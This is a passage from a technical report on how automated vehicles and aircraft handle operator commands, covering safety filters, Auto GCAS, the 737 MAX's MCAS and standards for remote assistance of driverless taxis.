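*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) generates H from a simulated driver. The simulation uses ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, decide and act. The simulated driver follows another car and chooses an acceleration based on the time gap between the two cars.

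A learning program presented the simulated driver with many sequences of time gaps and recorded the responses. It treated two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver responded the same way to whatever gaps came next. With four possible gap sizes, the resulting driver model had 13 states and 52 transitions. A second program then looked for a control strategy that works for every behavior the model allows.

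The resulting controller has three modes. It normally accepts the driver's choice of acceleration. If the gap becomes risky, it gives the driver a hint to look again, and if the gap becomes dangerous, it overrides the driver and brakes. At one point in the simulation, the driver chose an acceleration of 2 when the time gap had rounded down to zero, and the controller applied −1 instead.

The published sample also contains an entry that the paper doesn't explain but should. In normal mode, where the car should do what the driver chooses, the driver chose −2 and the car applied +1, so it sped up when the driver wanted to slow down. This may come from a delay between choosing and acting.

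This approach is more realistic than assuming no input, and the designer doesn't have to prepare for every possible input. But the guarantee holds only for the 13-state driver model, which doesn't include swerving, pressing the wrong pedal or misreading a warning. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to refine the model when tests against the full simulation reveal failures, but they haven't yet applied that step or tested the controller with real people. They acknowledge that such control strategies may depend on mental states of the driver that a real car can't observe.

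*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) presents a system that updates its description of the operator while it runs, so it doesn't have to assume that the operator is fully rational or understands the robot. It could adapt to an unusual operator, but it may learn too slowly to help with a single sudden mistake.

### Whether real operators stay within H

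All of these guarantees depend on real operators staying within H, which is their weakest premise. Published proofs often omit it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on controlling and verifying physical systems. Of the assumptions it classified, less than 6% were about human behaviour. The survey excluded research on people interacting with such systems, so the low share partly reflects the choice of papers. But a proof that leaves out the operator in effect covers only the case where the operator gives no input.

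Showing that operators nearly always follow procedure is not enough, because well-meant interventions cluster in emergencies, when an operator thinks the procedure no longer fits. Suppose drivers stay within H on 999 of every 1,000 journeys, but one journey in 2,000 involves an emergency and drivers leave H in half of those. Despite the excellent overall record, the guarantee fails in half of the cases it was meant for.

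Designers can make the premise more reliable by restricting what the controls allow. For example, Waymo's tool for creeping a stuck car forward allows so few inputs that a designer can include all of them in H. The controls are much harder to restrict for a driver in the car, who needs the full range of steering and braking in some emergencies.

### Monitoring the assumption

Where operators might leave H, the system can check for this as it runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. Applied to the 45-metre braking specification, with invented figures for the signal and threshold, the list could look like this:

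| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The driver does not accelerate after the car decides to brake |
| Signal | Accelerator position, read 100 times a second |
| Threshold | Pedal down for more than 0.1 seconds |
| Response and deadline | Full braking within 0.69 seconds of the press |
| Who resolves it | The driver, once the car has stopped |

According to the braking calculation, if the driver accelerates at 3 m/s² from 45 metres away, the car can still stop only if full braking starts within 0.69 seconds. A warning sound would probably leave the driver too little time to react. The monitor therefore helps only if the car is allowed to brake against the driver's wishes, which the next section discusses.

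Automated insulin delivery often assumes that users announce their meals, and an unannounced meal is much harder to detect than a pressed pedal. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) trained a separate detector for each of five patients, using their glucose and insulin records. The detectors were 60% to 69% accurate on data with equal numbers of meal and no-meal examples, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

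Unannounced meals are less common in real life, so false alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose one period in ten contains an unannounced meal, and the detector is right 65% of the time whether or not there was one. In 100 periods, it would raise about 6.5 correct alarms and 31.5 false ones. A pump that responded by delivering extra insulin would often endanger the user, so it should instead ask whether the user has eaten.

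Asking the operator is a common response in other systems too. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed 34 developers about how their systems handle violations and errors. The most common answer was notifying a human operator, at 30%, while 20% reported handing control to the operator and only 3% reported taking it away. Handing over control makes sense when a sensor fails, but it is a poor response when the operator has misunderstood the situation.

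Developers can also prove properties of the monitor itself. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that its monitor for people working with robots always chooses the least restrictive action that its safety policy allows. The proof rules out a class of programming errors, but it doesn't show that the monitor has assessed the risk correctly, so a worker whom the sensors miss could still be in danger.

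### When the fallback is a stop

When an assumption fails, many systems stop the machine. Under the braking specification, a stopped car always counts as safe, because the obstacle must be at least v²/16 metres away and v is zero. A car standing on a railway crossing therefore satisfies the specification.

Braking can also endanger whoever is behind. Suppose a second car with the same brakes is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes one second to react. During that second the front car slows by 8 m/s. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the second is still going 8 m/s (29 km/h) faster than the first when it hits it. A specification that includes only the obstacle in front would not cover this collision.

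Brettin and colleagues describe earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the simulations' assumptions, this braking was unsafe. They therefore distinguish between a minimal risk condition and a safe state, since a car may reach the most stable stop available to it and still pose an unacceptable risk.

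*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of what can go wrong when automated vehicles stop. About ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several automated vehicles pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another automated vehicle stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. Like Tesla's crash reports, the collection leaves out successes, so it can't show how often stopping does more harm than good.

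Moving to a better stopping place can be dangerous too. In one case in the collection, from San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her when it moved again to pull over.

Tandon and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles be able to interpret gestures and spoken instructions, so that a police officer could wave one out of the way. This would help, but it would also allow strangers to act as operators. The designers would have to decide which of the strangers' inputs belong in H, including whether to count well-meant signals from someone who can't see the whole road.

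A specification can cover some of these cases by including the car's location, the traffic behind it and how long it may have to stand there. A stop might be acceptable for an hour on a quiet side street but for only a few seconds on a motorway. The car also needs a way to leave. If that depends on a remote driver, the fallback reintroduces the risks of remote driving, as in Tesla's low-speed crashes.

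Where no stop is acceptable, such as on a railway crossing, the safest rule is for the car to enter only if it can reach the other side without anyone's help. Careful human drivers already do this by waiting until there is room beyond the tracks.

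## Systems that limit or refuse operator commands

A machine can meet some safety specifications only by changing or ignoring the operator's commands. For example, if a driver presses the accelerator just after emergency braking starts, the car may have to keep braking to avoid a crash. But the driver may have a good reason to accelerate, in which case overriding the command can create danger.

### How a safety filter works

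A safety filter is software that checks each command, human or automatic, and changes only those that would take the system out of its safety envelope. It usually substitutes the nearest command that keeps the system inside. An operator who gives only safe commands would not notice the filter.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which expresses the system's safety margin as a single number. The number is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast it can shrink. If h is the margin and α is a fraction that the designer chooses, every command must satisfy:

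h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

The margin can therefore lose at most the fraction α of its value in each step, and it never falls below zero.

Suppose an operator drives a trolley towards a line it must not cross, holding the lever at 1.5 m/s. The margin is the distance to the line, the filter runs ten times a second, and the trolley can change speed instantly. In each step, the filter lets the trolley cover up to a tenth of the remaining distance if α is 0.1, or all of it if α is 1.

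| Distance to the line | Operator's command | Speed allowed, α = 0.1 | Speed allowed, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

The filter starts slowing the trolley 1.5 metres from the line at the lower setting and 15 centimetres from it at the higher one. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this fraction as an adjustable setting that ranges from a permissive check to early, damped intervention.

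A car can't change speed instantly, so its margin has to be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. With α at 1, the filter doesn't intervene until the obstacle is about 25 metres away, and then it brakes fully. With α at 0.1, it starts braking gently at 45 metres. The gentler filter is more comfortable, but it interferes with a driver who plans to steer around the obstacle and still has plenty of room.

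### When the filter has no good command

*Physical AI*, a survey of robotics (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), lists conditions for the guarantee: the system must start inside the envelope, the filter's model of the machine must be valid, its sensor data must be fresh, and at least one safe command must be available.

Near the edge of the operating envelope, a safety filter's calculation can have no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where this happens because the safety limits conflict with what the motors or control surfaces can do. Two safety limits can also conflict with each other. If a car has an obstacle 25 metres ahead and a lorry close behind, there may be no amount of braking that satisfies both limits, and the designer has to decide in advance what the car does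 then.

A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that adding a filter to a controller that reliably reaches its goal can create unintended resting points. For example, a robot heading for a shelf behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar because the safe command closest to the controller's is to stand still.

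The filter also has to check the command that the machine will actually carry out, so Guler and colleagues put theirs after the step that blends the human and automatic commands.

### Last-moment and gradual correction on a racetrack

In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute tested how people respond to the two styles of correction. They had 83 people drive a racing car around the Silverstone circuit in a realistic simulator, with one slower car to overtake.

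Each person drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's assigned help, if any, then five more without help. In the middle session, 29 people had a last-moment filter, 29 had a gradual one and 25 had none. Everyone knew they might receive AI assistance in that session, but not which kind.

Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how close a command would bring the car to leaving the track or hitting the other car. The network had learned to do this over three weeks of simulated driving. The last-moment filter did nothing until the estimated margin reached zero, then took over the steering and pedals completely. The gradual filter limited how fast the margin could shrink and stayed close to the driver's input. In both groups, arrows on the screen showed each correction.

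The gradual filter brought failures close to zero. Drivers who had it left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer failures than drivers with the last-moment filter, but that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in collisions among the three groups.

The filters differed more clearly in how they intervened. The gradual filter corrected the driver for 30.3% of the session and the last-moment filter for 19.7%. But on controls that run from −1 to 1, the average change to the driver's input was 0.184 with the gradual filter and 0.305 with the last-moment filter. Drivers with the gradual filter reported feeling significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and not significantly less than those with no filter. They were also more satisfied than either other group.

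People therefore seem to mind large corrections more than frequent ones. This makes gradual filters easier to accept, but it may also lead drivers to overestimate their ability, because someone who feels in control while the software adjusts nearly a third of their driving may mistake its braking for their own. In the last session, without help, average lap times got worse in both filter groups and improved in the unassisted group. The differences were not statistically significant, but Oh and colleagues consider over-reliance a possible explanation.

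The study has other limits. Nobody could get hurt, and the simulator gave no sensation of movement. The learned network provides no formal guarantee of safety. When the researchers let the filter search all possible commands for the nearest safe one, its safety record was unsatisfactory, so they restricted it to mixtures of the driver's command and the network's emergency manoeuvre. Drivers also rated the last-moment filter less predictable than no filter, but their answers to the two predictability questions agreed so poorly that this result means little.

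The study shows that a filter can correct people's driving errors without annoying them much. Its biggest limit as evidence about refusal is that the filter received data on everything that mattered (the track, the driver's car and the nearest opponent), and no driver had a good reason for a command that the filter rejected. The study therefore didn't test what happens when a filter rejects a command that was right.

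### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airliners have had both hard and soft limits for decades. In Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, beginning with the A320 in 1988, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. As long as the system is working normally, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, or stalling. Boeing's traditional approach is to warn and resist. In a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back once the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

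A hard limit lets a pilot use the aircraft's full safe performance without having to judge where the limit is. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese and landed on the Hudson River. The stall protection let the captain hold the nose up at low speed without losing control, and all 155 people on board survived. But American investigators also found that the same software weakened his last nose-up commands just before the aircraft touched the water.

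Soft limits let operators exceed them in an emergency that the designers didn't foresee. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, twice the A320's hard limit of 2.5 g. This bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco. With the A320's limit, it might have hit the sea. But a hard limit on bank might have stopped it from rolling over.

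These cases don't show which approach is safer overall, and comparing the manufacturers' accident rates wouldn't either, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes and operators. A predictable weakness of hard limits is that pilots may come to rely on them. When ice blocked a speed sensor on Air France Flight 447, its flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection, which made pulling the nose up much more dangerous.

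### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It doesn't limit the pilot in ordinary flight. According to Aviation Today (2018), it takes control only after an alert pilot would have reacted, flies the aircraft clear and then returns control.

In a fighter, an automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn more tightly, so versions for them also need to be able to make climbing turns to the left or right.

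FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the system, gives its three rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The system's purpose comes last for two reasons. The system switches itself off if it can't verify its orientation sensors, because a pull-up might then fly the aircraft into the ground. And if it often pulled up needlessly, pilots would turn it off, as they already have with simpler systems. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US aviation regulator, observe that pilots of small aircraft frequently ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off too often.

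LeClair and colleagues also want a pilot to be able to disconnect the system immediately. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise requires that the pilot be able to intervene during a recovery. The system therefore takes control from a pilot who is unconscious or hasn't noticed the ground, but a pilot can deliberately take it back. A disoriented pilot could still do so when they shouldn't.

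Auto-GCAS has a very good record. In 2016 it saved an F-16 whose pilot had lost consciousness, its fourth confirmed save, according to Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016). *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the latest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

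These figures come from organisations that developed or sell the system, and a count of saves leaves out any flight on which the system made things worse. But a pilot who was unconscious in a dive would almost certainly have died without it, so comparing intervention with doing nothing is much easier here than at Mountain View.

Airlines don't have automatic ground collision avoidance, and in 2018 Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans for such a system in the near future. LeClair and colleagues tested an experimental version for small aircraft on 53 flights. It avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely activated needlessly, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

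### The argument for refusal

The case for letting a machine refuse a command rests on three premises:

- The safety envelope is right, so that leaving it really is more dangerous than staying inside.
- The sensors are right about where the system is.
- The operator knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't.

If all three premises hold, refusing the command prevents harm. Auto GCAS works so well largely because they nearly always hold when it acts. Flying into a mountain is worse than any other option, the terrain map and navigation are accurate, and the pilot is very unlikely to have a good reason to do it. In most other systems, at least one of the premises is weaker.

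Designers build the envelope from the situations they have thought of, so the safest action can fall outside it. The 747's crew survived by leaving the range that designers consider safe. Similarly, a driver trapped on a railway crossing between lowered barriers should drive through one of them. A collision filter whose envelope doesn't account for trains would treat the barrier as an obstacle and hold the car in front of it, even though the filter was working as designed.

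Engineers could add trains to the envelope, and after years of use it may cover most common cases. But it will still miss rare ones, which are where an operator is most likely to have a good reason for an unusual command. The first premise is therefore safest to rely on when the envelope covers a single, simple danger, such as hitting the ground, and riskiest when it has to cover everything that can happen on a road.

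### The Boeing 737 MAX and the second premise

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when the sensors are wrong. The plane had a function called MCAS, meant to make it handle like earlier 737s when the nose was unusually high. MCAS followed a few fixed rules and was not AI, and it behaved as programmed.

MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down. Boeing removed that protection for MCAS because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

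On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly brought it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly, and shortly afterwards the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' manual had not described MCAS. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and completed the flight.

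On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read almost 60 degrees too high. The crew knew about MCAS and switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

On both flights, the pilots could tell that the nose was dropping, and the second sensor disagreed with the first. The information needed to reject the false reading was on board, but MCAS didn't use it.

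Boeing's redesign, which American regulators approved in November 2020, corrected both how MCAS uses its sensors and how much control it has over the stabiliser. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Limiting the system's control matters more in general, because the limit still helps if the sensors fail in a way the designers overlooked.

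Comparing sensors doesn't always identify the faulty ones. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in nearly the same position as the aircraft climbed. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, because it disagreed with the other two. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it. The crew later switched off part of the air data system, which removed the protection.

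AI-enabled systems have a similar weakness if the planner and the safety filter rely on the same perception software. Gao and colleagues warn that a failure in shared sensing or computing can disable both at once. If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian, a filter that uses the planner's list of objects will approve a path through that pedestrian. If the list includes a pedestrian who isn't there, the filter may refuse every command to move.

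LeClair and colleagues limit the damage from such errors by sending their ground avoidance system's commands through a separate autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates, whatever the command. A single fault in the avoidance software therefore can't suddenly move the controls to their limits, although it could still become dangerous if the pilot didn't respond in time.

### What the operator may know

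Whether the third premise holds depends on who the operator is. All three premises probably held at Mountain View, because the software was tracking the motorcycle that the test driver had missed. A safety filter with the same data could have limited his swerve to a small movement within the lane and braked.

A test driver is in the car because the developers don't yet trust its software. A filter that overrode the driver whenever the software detected a danger would also do so when the software was wrong, which is when the developers need the driver to intervene. A company could reasonably add such a filter only once it had separate evidence that the car tracked nearby vehicles reliably.

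It is more reasonable for a car to refuse a command from a remote agent than one from a driver inside it. A driver in an ordinary car sees the road directly and may know things that no sensor can detect, such as that a passenger needs to get to hospital. A remote agent usually sees the scene through the car's own cameras, so on most questions the agent has no more evidence than the car does. The main exception is information from elsewhere, such as a phone call from the police about a gunman ahead. Several robotaxi companies say that their cars can refuse remote commands.

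The agent may also interpret the same picture better than the software does. In that case the agent supplies judgement rather than new evidence, and a filter that always favoured the software's interpretation would make the agent useless. It makes more sense for the filter to check facts that the car can measure reliably, such as the distance to a solid object, and leave interpretation to the agent.

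The harm a wrong refusal can do matters as much as how often it happens. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS normally interrupts the pilot for a few seconds, while a needless push from the original MCAS could kill everyone on board. Designers can therefore accept weaker evidence for the three premises if the operator can easily undo the refusal.

### Compromises between refusing and obeying

A system can leave the final decision to the operator and still make a harmful command harder to give. Designers can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much time they need.

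| Compromise | Time the operator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and give a reason | Several seconds | The reason comes from the same process model that may be wrong |
| Ask for confirmation | A few seconds | People confirm out of habit if the system asks too often |
| Yield to sustained force | About a second | An operator who is right has to wait, and one who is wrong can still win |
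| A stop that always works | Almost none | Stopping may itself be dangerous |

Giving a reason helps most when the reason includes a fact the operator lacks. The message "Path blocked" gives a remote agent very little information. A picture with a box around the cyclist lets the agent check whether a cyclist is really there, although there was no time for such a check at Mountain View.

Asking for confirmation suits slow processes. In the earlier insulin example, the pump could have displayed "2 units still to act" and asked the user to confirm another 3.5. The user would keep the final say, which is important because the pump may have no record of a meal. But if the pump asked before every dose, most users would soon stop reading the message.

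Requiring sustained force works well against brief mistakes. In the earlier braking example, the car needed 54.6 metres to stop safely if the driver might press the accelerator for up to a second. Suppose the car instead ignores the accelerator for the first second of emergency braking and obeys it after that. If it starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it slows to 12 m/s by the end of that second and is 9 metres away, exactly the distance it still needs to stop. A one-second press then does no harm, and the car doesn't need to start braking any earlier to allow for it.

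However, when a driver has correctly spotted a false alarm, the car still slows by 8 m/s (29 km/h) before the pedal works. If a lorry is close behind, this could cause the collision the driver was trying to avoid. The car could shorten the delay when its sensors show a vehicle close behind or when its detection of the obstacle is less certain. The next section covers whether the law allows any delay.

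Force is also a poor test of whether the operator is right. A frightened driver may press a pedal hard by mistake, and a pilot with a good reason may not be strong enough to override the system. A system that yields to force also has to yield on every control that affects the result, which didn't happen at Nagoya.

"Stop" can mean several things, although a stop button seems the simplest guarantee of human authority. Gao and colleagues describe three categories of stop in an international machinery standard. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop halts the machine and keeps the power on. Cutting power makes sense for a saw, but a robot arm that loses power might drop its load, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall on someone.

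The Ethiopian crew had a kind of stop that always worked, and their switches did cut MCAS off from the stabiliser. But they then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which they couldn't turn. An operator who switches off a machine's automatic functions needs another way to control it that works in the conditions that made the switch-off necessary, and the designers have to test it in those conditions.

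## What standards and laws say about operators

A designer who relies on operators, or wants a machine to ignore some of their commands, has to consider the relevant standards and laws. Technical standards are mostly voluntary, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that a manufacturer has a much stronger legal defence if its work matches industry best practice.

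Most of these standards and laws treat people as a source of either help or misuse. A remote assistant who gives a driverless taxi a careful but wrong answer fits neither description well.

### Credit for drivers who can avoid harm

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards that arise when those electronics malfunction. In the 2018 edition, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how many people could avoid the harm (the controllability class). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the definition of class C2, in which "90% or more of all drivers or other traffic participants" can usually avoid harm.

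The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. The table shows how the controllability class changes the level for a fault that could kill someone in everyday driving.

| Class | People who can usually avoid harm | Required level | Target rate of dangerous random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | None | None |
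| C1 | 99% or more | ASIL B | Under 1 in 10 million hours (recommended) |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | ASIL C | Under 1 in 10 million hours |
| C3 | Less than 90% | ASIL D | Under 1 in 100 million hours |

A higher level also requires more thorough software testing. At ASIL B, the standard highly recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends showing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

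*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), which is about motors built into a car's wheels, singles out controllability as a rating that is hard to quantify. ISO 26262 accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers avoid harm as support for C2. But if only 86% of all drivers could avoid harm, 20 in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the test shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% can do so. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row, and 99% would take 299. According to the standard, a test for C1 may not be feasible.

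ISO 26262's controllability class reflects how many drivers can prevent a crash when a fault occurs, but not how many crashes drivers cause through well-meant interventions when there is no fault. Suppose 95% of drivers can handle a real steering fault, so the fault is in class C2 and leads to 0.05 crashes each time it occurs. If drivers also react to 100 false warnings for every real fault, and one in 1,000 of those reactions causes a crash, false warnings cause 0.1 crashes per fault, twice as many as the fault itself, yet the fault stays in class C2. Engineers could analyse the false warnings as a separate hazard, but ISO 26262 would cover them only if they came from a malfunction.

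A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, and a remote assistant who isn't watching can't react in time. Most faults therefore belong in C3 unless other road users can get out of the way, which makes the standard suitably strict about the taxi's hardware and software. But ISO's *Road vehicles* limits the standard to systems "installed in series production road vehicles", which, read literally, excludes the assistant's screen.

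### Misuse, learned software and the safety case

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera misreading an unusual scene. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer didn't intend but could have expected. Misuse can trigger a hazard directly, as when a driver switches on a motorway assistant in a town. It can also make a hazard worse, as when a driver isn't watching the road when the driver has to take over from the assistant.

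The remote agent in Austin gave a wrong answer to a question from Waymo's car, which is neither of these. ISO 21448 could still cover the wrong answer as a weakness in the intended design, such as an unclear prompt or a planner that relies too much on a single answer. But analysts who look for human error only under "misuse" would probably overlook it.

The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles have a similar gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable "misuse/errors", but only by "the vehicle occupants and other road users". Its definition of critical scenarios mentions human factors and miscommunication, so an approval authority could ask what happens when an operator is wrong, but the definition does not require it to.

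ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. It deals mainly with the learned software and its data, and very little with the people who operate the vehicle. Its dataset requirements could still matter, because a company that trains its software on recorded takeovers should have to show that the takeovers are good examples. The corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues measured might well not qualify.

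UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, is the most useful of these standards for the taxi. To follow it, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The standard lists many topics that the argument should address, including hazards from interactions with people. A company that relies on remote assistants for safety should therefore justify that reliance. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark, so the quality of the safety case depends on who writes and checks it.

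### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The driver must stay in the seat, belted and available. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a request, which it must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a fallback manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there has been a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on.

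Ten seconds is longer than the seven that drivers most often get in takeover experiments. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. But a driver isn't guaranteed ten safe seconds. If a lorry sheds its load just ahead, the car has to make an emergency manoeuvre on its own.

The car must also check that the driver is available, and it may use signs of attention such as where the driver is looking. It can't check whether the driver has understood the traffic. A driver who looks up, grabs the wheel and swerves into an occupied lane could meet the regulation's conditions for taking over.

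The separate UN rules for driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, assume the driver never disengages from driving. The Council of the EU listed both regulations among those the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026.

### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the same forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulations require a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

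One of the two texts, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December. According to the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The new rules leave remote assistance largely unsettled. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to "remote" functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the working group's plans lists remote assistance among the matters that the first version doesn't address.

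The group can't easily borrow a definition, because researchers and regulators use the same words differently. Shi and colleagues cite a scheme in which "remote intervention" means overriding the automation, for example by making the vehicle stop. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed explanation of the UN rules uses the phrase for helping a system that continues to do all the driving. A company could build remote intervention as one text defines it and not meet the other's definition.

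### Who may do what to a driverless taxi

Since 2021, Germany's road traffic law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres remotely. A separate ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025, allows remote driving in approved areas for a five-year trial period.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, approved in April 2026, has separate requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* applies them to commercial services as well as testing.

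| Question | EU approval rules | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a distant person drive the taxi? | No | Only under the remote driving ordinance | Yes, with a permit |
| May a distant person approve a manoeuvre? | Yes, while the taxi is standing still | Yes | Yes |
| Where should the taxi stop? | In the safest possible place | Wherever the traffic makes it safest | An assistant must be able to stop it in its current path |

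The EU rules allow someone outside the vehicle to drive it after a fallback stop, but only from within 10 metres, in direct sight of it and at no more than 6 km/h. The vehicle must also keep detecting obstacles and help the driver stop. Tesla's remote drivers, who work from much farther away and at up to 16 km/h, could not operate under these rules. Most of their crashes happened well below 6 km/h, so the requirements for direct sight and continued obstacle detection would probably have helped more than the speed limit.

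California's stopping rule could conflict with the others. A remote assistant must be able to bring the taxi to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there. This helps if the taxi is about to hit someone, but it could also leave the taxi on a railway crossing. The section on remote assistants doesn't require the company to show that the stop would be safe. The same rules define a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active lane from which someone has to retrieve the taxi or drive it away. A well-meant remote stop, made with a function the rules require, could therefore become an immobilization that the company has to report.

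### What has changed in the United States

The 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found a "patchwork of safety practices" and no federal standards for remote assistance, and none appears to have been issued by early December 2026. All seven companies the senator asked refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Federal regulators require companies to report certain crashes. They also encourage safety self-assessments, but Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) explains that these are voluntary and that regulators neither approve nor comment on them.

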